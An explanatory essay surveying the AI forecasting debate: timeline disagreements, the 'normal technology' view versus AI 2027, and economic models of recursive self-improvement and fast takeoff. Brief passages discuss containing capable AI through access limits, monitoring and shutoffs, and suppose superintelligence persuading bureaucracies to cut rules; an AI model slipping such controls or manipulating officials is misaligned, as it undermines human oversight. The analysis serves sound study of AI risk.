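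Erdil's median of 2040 is compatible with a 20% chance of an explosion in the next three years. But the median alone is a poor summary of what he believes, because it doesn't show how the probability is spread over time. If, as a rough approximation, we treat the explosion and full automation as one event, a 20% chance over three years is about 7% a year. The chance after that needs to be only about 4% a year to reach 50% by 2040. So at 20%, the top of his range, Erdil thinks full automation is more likely in any of the next three years than in a typical year of the 2030s. This makes sense if the present boom either sets off the loop soon or runs into limits on chips and data that take a long time to relieve. At 10%, the chance is instead about 3.5% a year for the next three years and 5% a year after that.

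Kokotajlo's argument has two steps. First, AI companies fully automate AI research, probably in 2027 but perhaps a year or two later. Then progress accelerates, and the remaining weaknesses of AI, such as needing far more data than people do to learn something, disappear fairly quickly. Erdil mainly doubts the second step, because he thinks the evidence for such a strong feedback loop is too weak to justify high confidence.

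Erdil is a skeptic about takeoff and, by current standards, about timelines. He doesn't doubt that AI will be powerful, and even his near-term expectations are high. He thinks AIs in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for PC games, and control robots to do simple jobs like folding laundry at roughly human speed. He also agrees with Kokotajlo that society lacks a sensible plan, though he thinks it is too early to pause. They have a separate disagreement about risk, because they differ on how well future AIs would treat people and on how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice.

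*Broad Timelines*, an essay by Ord published by Forethought, repeats Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant something like 10 to 20 years. By that earlier standard, Erdil's 2040 forecast would have counted as short. The essay gives his earlier median for the full automation of remote work as 2045. If "full automation" in his 2040 forecast also includes physical work, his timeline has shortened by more than the five years between the two dates.

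### Is the dispute really philosophical?

Erdil and Barnett disagreed despite having the same evidence, and some observers conclude that the whole dispute is about something other than evidence. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the participants into "transformationalists", who think continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who don't think AI can or will change it that much. Fisher and Severini deliberately ignore whether the change would be good or bad, so an enthusiastic chief executive and a researcher who expects extinction both count as transformationalists.

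Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is probable. Weak skeptics are willing to make long-term technology forecasts but expect slower growth or a different curve. Strong skeptics think such forecasts are meaningless, or at least much less useful than short-term ones. Since "strong" refers to certainty and not to dates, Kokotajlo and Erdil both seem to be weak transformationalists. The scheme works well for separating people who will discuss superintelligence from people who won't, but it doesn't help much with disagreements within the first group.

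They argue that the camps disagree more about the philosophy and history of technological change than about the technology itself. They trace the disagreement to three questions they think science cannot settle.

One philosophical question is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether we could recognize it if it did. Philosophers like John Searle have argued that it can't. But most of the forecasts don't depend on the answer. For example, an Automated Coder has arrived if a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, whether or not the AI understands anything.

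Another question is how far ahead anyone should try to forecast. The inventor Ray Kurzweil fits a single accelerating curve to everything from the Big Bang to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in his 2024 work on AI and productivity, refused to look more than ten years ahead. Here the thesis seems right, because no experiment can show how much evidence someone should demand before believing a claim. But the question matters less as the predicted dates get closer. Acemoglu's ten years now cover every date in the table except Erdil's and those Amodei gives for biology.

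The third is whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks. Growth accelerates if they do, stays steady if the two keep pace, and stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster. This is close to the condition that Good's argument left open, and it is at least partly measurable. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep progress constant. Whether AI can supply that extra effort is a hard empirical question.

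For years Kurzweil argued with Theodore Modis, a forecaster who thought Kurzweil's exponential curves were the early parts of S-curves, which level off. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so existing data couldn't settle the argument, and Kurzweil said they disagreed only about when the leveling would happen. But Modis also fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and got a ceiling of about 72%. In the United States the figure is now around 92%. The historian Henry Adams erred in the other direction. In the 1900s he extrapolated from coal and other trends, and expected progress to become practically infinite by 2025. Anyone can now check that both forecasts were wrong, but answers to questions like these may come too late to be useful.

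### What experts disagree about when they argue

Koçak and colleagues tested something close to this thesis by analyzing experts' arguments. They extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's effects, along with the premises behind them, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. They then sorted each premise into one of five categories: a fact about the present, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment. Two language models did each step independently, and a third combined their answers.

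They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave over 9,000 pairs. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. For those, the models looked for the clashing premises and separated root disagreements from ones that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved. The table gives the share of root disagreements in each category. The figure in brackets is the share to expect if people disagreed about each kind of premise as often as they used it.

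| Kind of premise | Existential risk | Employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause and effect | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) |
| Present fact | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) |
| Value judgment | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) |

Definitions account for only a small part of the disagreement. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, are a typical pair. Both think extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AIs could help people recover from a catastrophic failure.

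This fits half of the philosophical thesis. The experts mostly don't disagree about what AI is like now, but they also don't disagree much about definitions or values, where one would expect a philosophical dispute. They disagree more about forecasts and causal claims, which evidence can change. The best support for Fisher and Severini comes from the employment debate, where optimists rely on the historical pattern of technology creating new jobs and pessimists say that AI breaks the pattern. Whether history is still a guide is the kind of question Fisher and Severini had in mind, even if it counts as a forecast here.

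The study is a limited test because it asks about danger and jobs, not when AI will arrive. It also covers only one podcast and can pair a guest from 2018 with one from 2026, who may disagree about the future partly because they were looking at different technology. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but that checked only the extraction, not the sorting of disagreements. Still, Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, in which opposing experts argued for months, reached the same conclusion.

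The

 strongest argument against a purely philosophical reading is that people keep changing their minds without changing their philosophy of history. Constantin reports that Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month, along with METR's assessment of Anthropic. Philosophy probably does affect how much evidence a person needs before changing their mind.

### Laboratories and universities

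Researchers' views also seem to vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome, such as AI's inability to come up with original ideas or to tell which ideas are good.

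Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen of the 25 also expressed skepticism at some point about explosive growth because of technical limits, most often computing power. At least 11 people, close to half, must have done both, so sorting the researchers into skeptics and believers would hide much of this overlap. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

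The participants explained the split in several ways. One academic said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. Others pointed out that believers are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. These explanations could all be true, but they are weak evidence about whether an explosion will happen.

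Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. Ten came through personal connections, including a training program in AI safety. People who worry about the subject were probably more willing to spend an hour on it, so the figure of 20 out of 25 isn't a reliable estimate for AI researchers in general. This bias is less likely to explain the overlap between doubt and worry, because a sample of worried people would, if anything, contain fewer doubters. The interviews are also more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

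### Short, long or broad?

Ord objects to framing the debate as short versus long timelines. In Forethought's essay, he argues that most people should have broad timelines, meaning a probability distribution that includes both early and late dates. One reason is that well-informed people disagree so much that making a narrow forecast means assuming most of one's peers are wrong. The other is that those peers are themselves very unsure. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil's 2023 forecasts of when remote work would be automated had medians that were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a great deal.

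At the time of the essay, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the single most likely year for TED-AI, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when TED-AI will arrive, and he thinks that is a better summary than "four years". Ord's own median, for AI that could take over if misaligned and that doubles the pace of science and technology, is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away.

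Some of the disagreement may be about emphasis. People who worry about AI stress that it could transform the world within a few years, because even a modest chance of that is important. People with more conservative forecasts say 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true under Ord's distribution and could both be true under Erdil's.

This is a good objection to using one date to represent a person, but people with broad distributions can still disagree. A 20% chance and a 50% chance of an explosion within about three years are different forecasts, and what happens will be evidence for one over the other. Distributions can also narrow. By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while Kokotajlo had previously given 27% for a slightly longer period. Ord's appeal to disagreement among peers is also weaker when some of those peers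 haven't yet considered the newest evidence.

For many decisions, the remaining difference may not matter much. Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the plausible range to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Mowshowitz gives much higher odds for 2027 than Ord does, but makes nearly the same point. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing happens in 2027.

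## Why might AI change the world only gradually?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades. The word "normal" has misled many readers. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan compared AI's impact to that of the Industrial Revolution, so by the usual definition he is predicting transformative AI. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with the *AI 2027* team and published in Asterisk in November 2025, he and Kapoor say AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines have taken over most physical work. They don't expect this to happen suddenly or to leave people without control.

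Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually because, they argue, its benefits and harms come from its deployment, which has speed limits that better models can't remove. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt this view, just as disappointment with GPT-5 shouldn't have persuaded anyone of it. This is consistent, but it means that news about capabilities can hardly count against their view. Rapid adoption in work where mistakes have serious consequences would count against it, and they recommend continuing to track the adoption rate.

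### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt a standard account of how earlier technologies spread.

| Stage | What happens | What limits its speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Researchers find better methods, such as large language models | Chips, money and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Products have to learn from real use, where mistakes cost something |
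| Early adoption | People and firms start using the products | People take time to change their habits and learn what a product gets wrong |
| Adaptation | Organizations, professions and laws change to suit the technology | Many people have to agree, and some institutions barely change |

They put the least weight on the limit to invention, because they want the argument to hold even if methods improve arbitrarily fast. But they point out that for decades most AI researchers neglected neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. They also cite an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers.

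At the innovation stage, general methods have made some products almost trivial to build. A translation app used to be a major project and now needs little more than a language model. But the systems that choose what people see on social media still need roughly a million lines of ordinary code around the AI. Organizations also rely on unwritten knowledge, so much of the work of adapting a product to one company may have to be repeated at the next. And companies learn what to build by watching how people use the last version, so slow adoption slows innovation.

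Adaptation is the slowest stage. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the costs of keeping it are enormous. Narayanan said in July 2026 that adaptation to AI hadn't really started, even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

### Where the time goes: a hospital alarm

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, kills about 270,000 people a year in the United States, and doctors can treat it if they catch it early. Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, sells a model meant to predict it. The model seemed accurate when Epic tested it, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* describes the outside study that exposed the problem.

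One health system's alert tool gave about 30 false alarms for every real one. According to Bjarnason's *AI in healthcare*, the tool became useful only after a dedicated team began watching the alerts and contacting the staff treating the patient when one looked serious.

Duke University Hospital spent years developing its own tool, Sepsis Watch, before introducing it in the emergency department in November 2018. In *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, the anthropologist Elish (2018) studied this process and found that it depended heavily on the particular hospital. Hao (2023), in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, credits the tool's success to social and emotional labor as well as technical work.

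Because the machine learning methods already existed, most of the time went into fitting a model to a hospital's patients and records, getting doctors and nurses to take its warnings seriously, and working out whose job it was to respond. The next hospital has to repeat much of this work, and a better algorithm would help with only some of it.

The AI Futures Project thinks examples like this are out of date. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that a hospital had to buy and install a sepsis model and teach people to use it, whereas a doctor can just open a chatbot. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in their guide with an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

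The two surveys asked different questions, and both figures are old. But the AI Futures Project is right that people can use chatbots without waiting for institutions that would have taken years to adopt a sepsis model. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion is still responsible for the decision, though, and the ward runs as it did before. Chatbots have made early adoption much faster but haven't sped up adaptation much.

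### Why a capable system may not be a reliable one

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor say this reveals very little about whether it could practice law, because the exam mostly tests knowledge, which language models are good at recalling. Preparing a legal filing is harder to grade than sorting requests by area of law, because it takes judgment and good lawyers may disagree about the right strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tasks that would change a profession most if automated are often the hardest to test.

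An AI agent can score well even on a realistic test and still be unreliable. In the July keynote, Narayanan gave the example of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. It might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company could use it for only those. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. The agent would get the same score in either case on the benchmarks his team examined.

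Small error rates also compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job correctly only about 37% of the time, if its mistakes are independent and go uncorrected.

Narayanan's team measured whether agents were consistent, handled small changes, detected their own failures, and failed in ways that people could undo. Over about 24 months of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This is good evidence that accuracy and reliability are different, but weaker evidence that reliability will stay low. Narayanan also says companies aren't yet designing agents for automation differently from agents that work alongside a person, so reliability may lag partly because companies have neglected it.

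AI has to learn slowly where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars learn in a similar loop, in which better cars can drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. That loop took more than two decades because companies couldn't safely scale up each round as fast as AlphaZero's developers could.

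The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. It concludes that self-driving cars were slow to arrive because AI needs too much data, a weakness that better AI could overcome. One reader objected that teenagers may have much of the necessary skill before they ever sit in a car. A bigger problem is that an AI that has learned to drive must still be proven safe. People have a century of experience with teenage drivers, but a new kind of driver has to build its own record. Serious crashes are rare, so that takes a lot of driving, however quickly the AI learned.

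### The electric factory

A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, factory owners swapped the steam engine for an electric one, kept everything else, and gained little. The big gains came after they realized that electricity could carry power wherever they needed it, which let them arrange the machines along a production line. They also had to train, hire and manage workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station.

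They expect AI to follow the same pattern. Companies that use an AI agent as a drop-in replacement for a worker are making the factory owners' mistake, and nobody yet knows what the equivalent of the production line will be. Narayanan guesses it will be software tailored to each person or team, perhaps written by its users instead of by software companies.

In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), Ethan Zuckerman objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. That seems true, but it could slow adoption, because hospitals and courts have good reason to be careful with a system whose mistakes they can't anticipate. A more serious difference is that a sufficiently capable AI could help people design better factories, which electricity couldn't do.

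### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of superintelligence usually confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People have vastly more power than their distant ancestors, with almost the same brains, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another of those tools. They therefore think the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent.

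The distinction also affects how they would prevent a catastrophe. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing but think people can stop a capable system from gaining much power, for example by restricting its access, monitoring its actions and building in automatic shutoffs. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that such measures would hold, so they focus on alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human interests.

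Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the error in these tasks comes from randomness, and that people are already close to the limit of what is possible.

The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit on forecasting ability should be near the human level. The fastest person can run about 25 miles an hour, but that is not a physical limit on speed. Forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, first when researchers identified unusually good forecasters and later when websites began combining predictions in better ways. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never treated human ability as fixed, since better tools, including AI, make people better forecasters too.

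This answer works only if the person using AI contributes something. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, a person working with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it. If much more work becomes like chess, people using AI will be no more capable than AI alone, and comparing the two won't be very reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that few tasks will be like this, and much of their argument depends on that prediction.

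### Six things that are easy to confuse

Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own work it had automated, and some people took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. In September 2026 Narayanan replied on Substack by distinguishing six things: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating whole processes, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. A company can have any one of these without the next.

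This doesn't show that the later steps are unlikely. If each of the five transitions had an 80% chance of happening once the previous one had, delegation would lead to an explosion about 33% of the time. At 90%, it would be about 59%. So the strength of Narayanan's argument depends on how likely each transition is.

Someone who delegates a task to AI may still have to check the result. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic's developers use AI to write more than 80% of the code for its AI systems but have to check it line by line. The need for human checking nearly disappears where a computer can do it instead, as with formal mathematical proofs.

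Automating some of the tasks in a process can fall far short of automating the whole process. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI did that third instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast. Making it ten times as fast would also require cutting the time for everything else by 85%.

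Automating a process might also not speed up progress. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. Narayanan fears that AI will make this worse because researchers who use the same models will have similar ideas, though he admits it is too early to tell. Events since September count somewhat against him. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Their inference is indirect, but if it is right, progress sped up before anyone had automated the whole research process, so the six things don't have to arrive in order.

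Whether faster progress amounts to recursive self-improvement depends on what a company means by the term. In the keynote, Narayanan pointed out that an AI could "build its successor" by suggesting hundreds of small changes, testing them automatically and keeping the ones that worked. Software has done similar things for years. At the other extreme, the AI would replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world whose ideas go into AI. Anthropic's definition in *When AI builds itself* is fairly demanding, since it requires an AI to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it hadn't reached that point and that reaching it wasn't inevitable.

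Finally, Narayanan doubts that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. He thinks it could greatly improve things that are easy to measure, such as speed and efficiency, but that creativity is different because nobody knows how to test for it. He also argues that the main bottlenecks are outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment, for example, often needs trials that involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

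The example shows that cures would arrive slowly, but AI might still become better than every medical researcher long before the first trial ended. That would be enough for superintelligence as most people define it. The objection would be stronger if AI needed the results of such trials to become that good. Tadepalli makes this point better by arguing that a superhuman AI researcher would lack data from other fields.

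### Will people always be needed for the informal work?

Narayanan expects AI to be able to do anything people understand well enough to specify as a task. People will do the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. So he expects a human bottleneck to remain even if AI automates every task in most cognitive jobs.

One problem is that AI keeps getting better at work that people specify badly. Programmers once had to write out the logic for every task. Machine learning let them supply examples instead, and now a vague sentence is often enough. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the early part of this progression as a "ladder of generality". Anyone who expects the progression to stop just before AI can do the work between tasks needs to explain why it would stop there.

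Evidence from research work is mixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, which takes informal judgment. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But somebody had already decided what each session was about, and a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve.

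If people call work "specifiable" as soon as AI can do it, the claim that AI does only specifiable work can never be wrong. To test the claim, someone would have to list the informal parts of a job now and check in a few years whether AI can do them.

Accountability is a better reason to expect people to remain. A hospital or software company may want someone who understands a decision and can answer for it, and a more capable AI doesn't remove that need. Narayanan also thinks the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control. But people stay necessary partly because institutions choose to keep them, and a company racing its competitors could choose otherwise. In a May 2025 debate with Kapoor, which dkalish describes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Lifland predicted that humans would monitor AI only briefly, until AI learned to do it better.

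### Can AI remove its own bottlenecks?

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the wrong adopters. It argues that although hospitals and courts are cautious, the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. For example, in 2025 the chatbot Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owners took it down only briefly, and millions of people went back to asking it for facts.

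The adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and use their own newest models immediately. They don't first have to do anything like redesigning a factory. So capability could rise quickly inside a laboratory before the rest of the economy has adapted to the previous generation of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, which is a large omission for anyone worried about an arms race.

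According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the central contrast is that in *AI 2027* a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think AI advances through repeated contact between research and everyday use. Their claim that risk comes from deployment is weakest when a company uses its own AI internally, because a system that runs the company's research has a great deal of access long before there is a product.

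After that, the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to help remove the remaining bottlenecks. This is plausible where the bottleneck is a lack of knowledge, but less so where a process takes a fixed amount of time. Factory owners took decades to adapt to electricity partly because nobody knew what an electric factory should look like, and a very capable AI might work out the equivalent in weeks. AI could also choose better drugs, so that fewer trials fail, but it couldn't shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

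Other bottlenecks are people who have to give permission. The AI Futures Project suggests that superintelligence could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. This would require AI to be very persuasive, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that its persuasive ability will be limited. The disagreement about how quickly AI will spread therefore depends partly on the disagreement about how far AI can surpass people.

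Narayanan and Kapoor admit in the 2025 guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

### What the two camps agreed on

At a workshop in July 2025, members of the two camps spent two days looking for near-term predictions they strongly disagreed on and, to their surprise, found none. The joint article that followed in Asterisk lists 11 points of agreement, about half of them on policy.

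The most important question is about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and act independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both camps agreed that AI would be a normal technology until about that point. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived and people deployed it within a decade, the normal-technology view would be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think no laboratory could build it without a long period of feedback from the outside world.

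Some of the shared predictions are hard to get wrong. One is that AI might match or exceed human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Progress so far fits this prediction. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark that asks AI to reproduce the results of published papers, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation 15 months later. Another is that it wouldn't be very surprising if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Narayanan measured slow growth in reliability, which is consistent with this prediction, but an AI that booked flights perfectly would be consistent with it too.

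The predictions about research have been less accurate. Both camps expected that in early 2029 AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, this autumn's results already make that look wrong, more than two years early. A defender of the prediction could argue that the AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem wasn't working independently, because people had posed the problem, but that would be a narrow defense. Both camps also thought that AI wouldn't be able to work by itself for long periods before strong AGI, but the AI worked on that problem for days.

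They had also agreed that before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, but not dramatically. People may disagree about whether 1.7 times the historical rate counts as dramatic.

In November 2025, both camps thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* camp said it only barely agreed. A year later, Lifland and colleagues thought TED-AI, which is close to strong AGI, was about as likely as not to arrive before 2028. The earlier agreement has mostly disappeared, though neither camp has been proved right, and the two now have the near-term disagreement they couldn't find at the workshop.

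## How could AI research done by AI cause a fast takeoff?

The case for a fast takeoff rests on AI companies using AI to build better AI. Small examples of this go back years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) lists cases in which AI found better ways to train neural networks, designed a more efficient method of multiplying matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems. Experts disagree about whether each speedup is enough to bring about the next, which depends on a few numbers that researchers have only begun to measure.

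### One trip around the loop

Suppose an AI company has a fixed number of chips. Its AI proposes a change to the training method, writes the code, runs an experiment and reads the results. After many attempts, the company has algorithms that need half as much computation to train and run a model of a given quality. It can now run twice as many copies of its AI researcher on the same chips, or train a better one with as much computation as before. Either way, research speeds up and the next improvement comes sooner.

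The improvement here is in algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains its next model with four times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold. This is close to a normal year's growth. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and a common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, though some estimates for the whole process of building a model are as high as tenfold.

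### When does each improvement pay for the next?

Most models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Let A be the level of the software, measured by its efficiency, and R the amount of research that goes into improving it. Then:

growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling the research doubles the speed of progress, and less than 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

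While people do the research, R grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does it, R can rise in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so the growth rate rises as the software improves only if λ is greater than β, which means r = λ/β is greater than 1.

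If λ = 1 and r = 2, then β = 0.5, and every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by about 1.41, so each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. If r is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last. The table shows how long the software would take to become about a thousand times more efficient (ten doublings) if the first doubling took three months.

| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
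| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 19 months |
| 1 | Just as long | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 13 years |

Values just above and just below 1 give similar results for the first few doublings, though the threshold at 1 gets most of the attention. The loop's speed when AI takes over the research also matters a lot.

The calculation so far assumes that research needs only thinking. AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and better software doesn't give the company more chips to test them on. Suppose research input is R = labor^α × compute^(1−α), where α is labor's share. If experiment compute is fixed, R rises only in proportion to A^α, and growth accelerates only if α·r is greater than 1. If labor and experiments matter equally, α is one half and r has to exceed 2. The explosive case in the table's top row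 then becomes steady exponential growth.

A loop that falls short of the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose r is 1, α is one half, and the company keeps adding chips at its usual rate. Each improvement then leads to a further improvement half as large, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2, so software progress eventually settles at twice its old speed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes passing the threshold from progressing fast. It uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which exceeds 1 when the effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. A company could pass that threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration.

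Cunningham and colleagues call growth above the threshold "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no more people or chips. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work because people define it differently, as METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) explains.

### The time each trip takes

With r = 2, the tenth doubling in the example takes four days, and the infinitely many doublings after it would fit into the next ten days. Nobody expects this to happen literally. Ord's paper is about why it can't and what could happen instead.

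The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI can't contribute to research until it has been built. Ord calls the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time, and proves that growth can reach a mathematical singularity (an infinite level at a finite date) only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. If every cycle takes at least a month, there will be no singularity, however much each generation improves on the last. Some cycles are much shorter than others, because an AI that improves the software tools around itself doesn't have to wait for a new model to train.

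Growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching a singularity. If each generation takes three months and adds the square of the current level, a starting level of 1 grows to 1,806 after one year and to over three million after 15 months. Ord concludes that this kind of growth is the default result of a strong feedback loop. Earlier models mostly leave out this possibility because their equations go straight from exponential growth to a singularity.

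Ord also points out that if A measures efficiency, the standard model describes an explosion of labor more than of intelligence, because it tracks only how many AI researchers a company can run. A real company could also make them smarter, so the model may give a lower limit on what is possible.

### What have the returns to research been?

If efficiency and research input both grow steadily for some years, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that each year AI models became about 2.5 times as efficient while research staff at leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is their ratio, 1.07.

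Other researchers have made the same comparison in other fields. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, found that AI software was probably improving faster than the number of researchers was growing, which implies an r above 1, and put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later got a central value of 1.2 from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) estimated r separately for vision and for language models. The last column of the table applies the α·r condition to each central estimate.

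| Evidence | r | Range | Labor's share must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | No share is enough |
| AI models on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 93% |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 83% |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 79% |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 53% |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which supports the fast-takeoff view. But if experiments with a fixed supply of chips account for half of research input, none of the estimates is high enough for a fast takeoff. The difference could be made up if AI researchers became smarter, not just more numerous. If doubling the software level multiplied useful labor by four instead of two, the required labor share of research input would be half as large.

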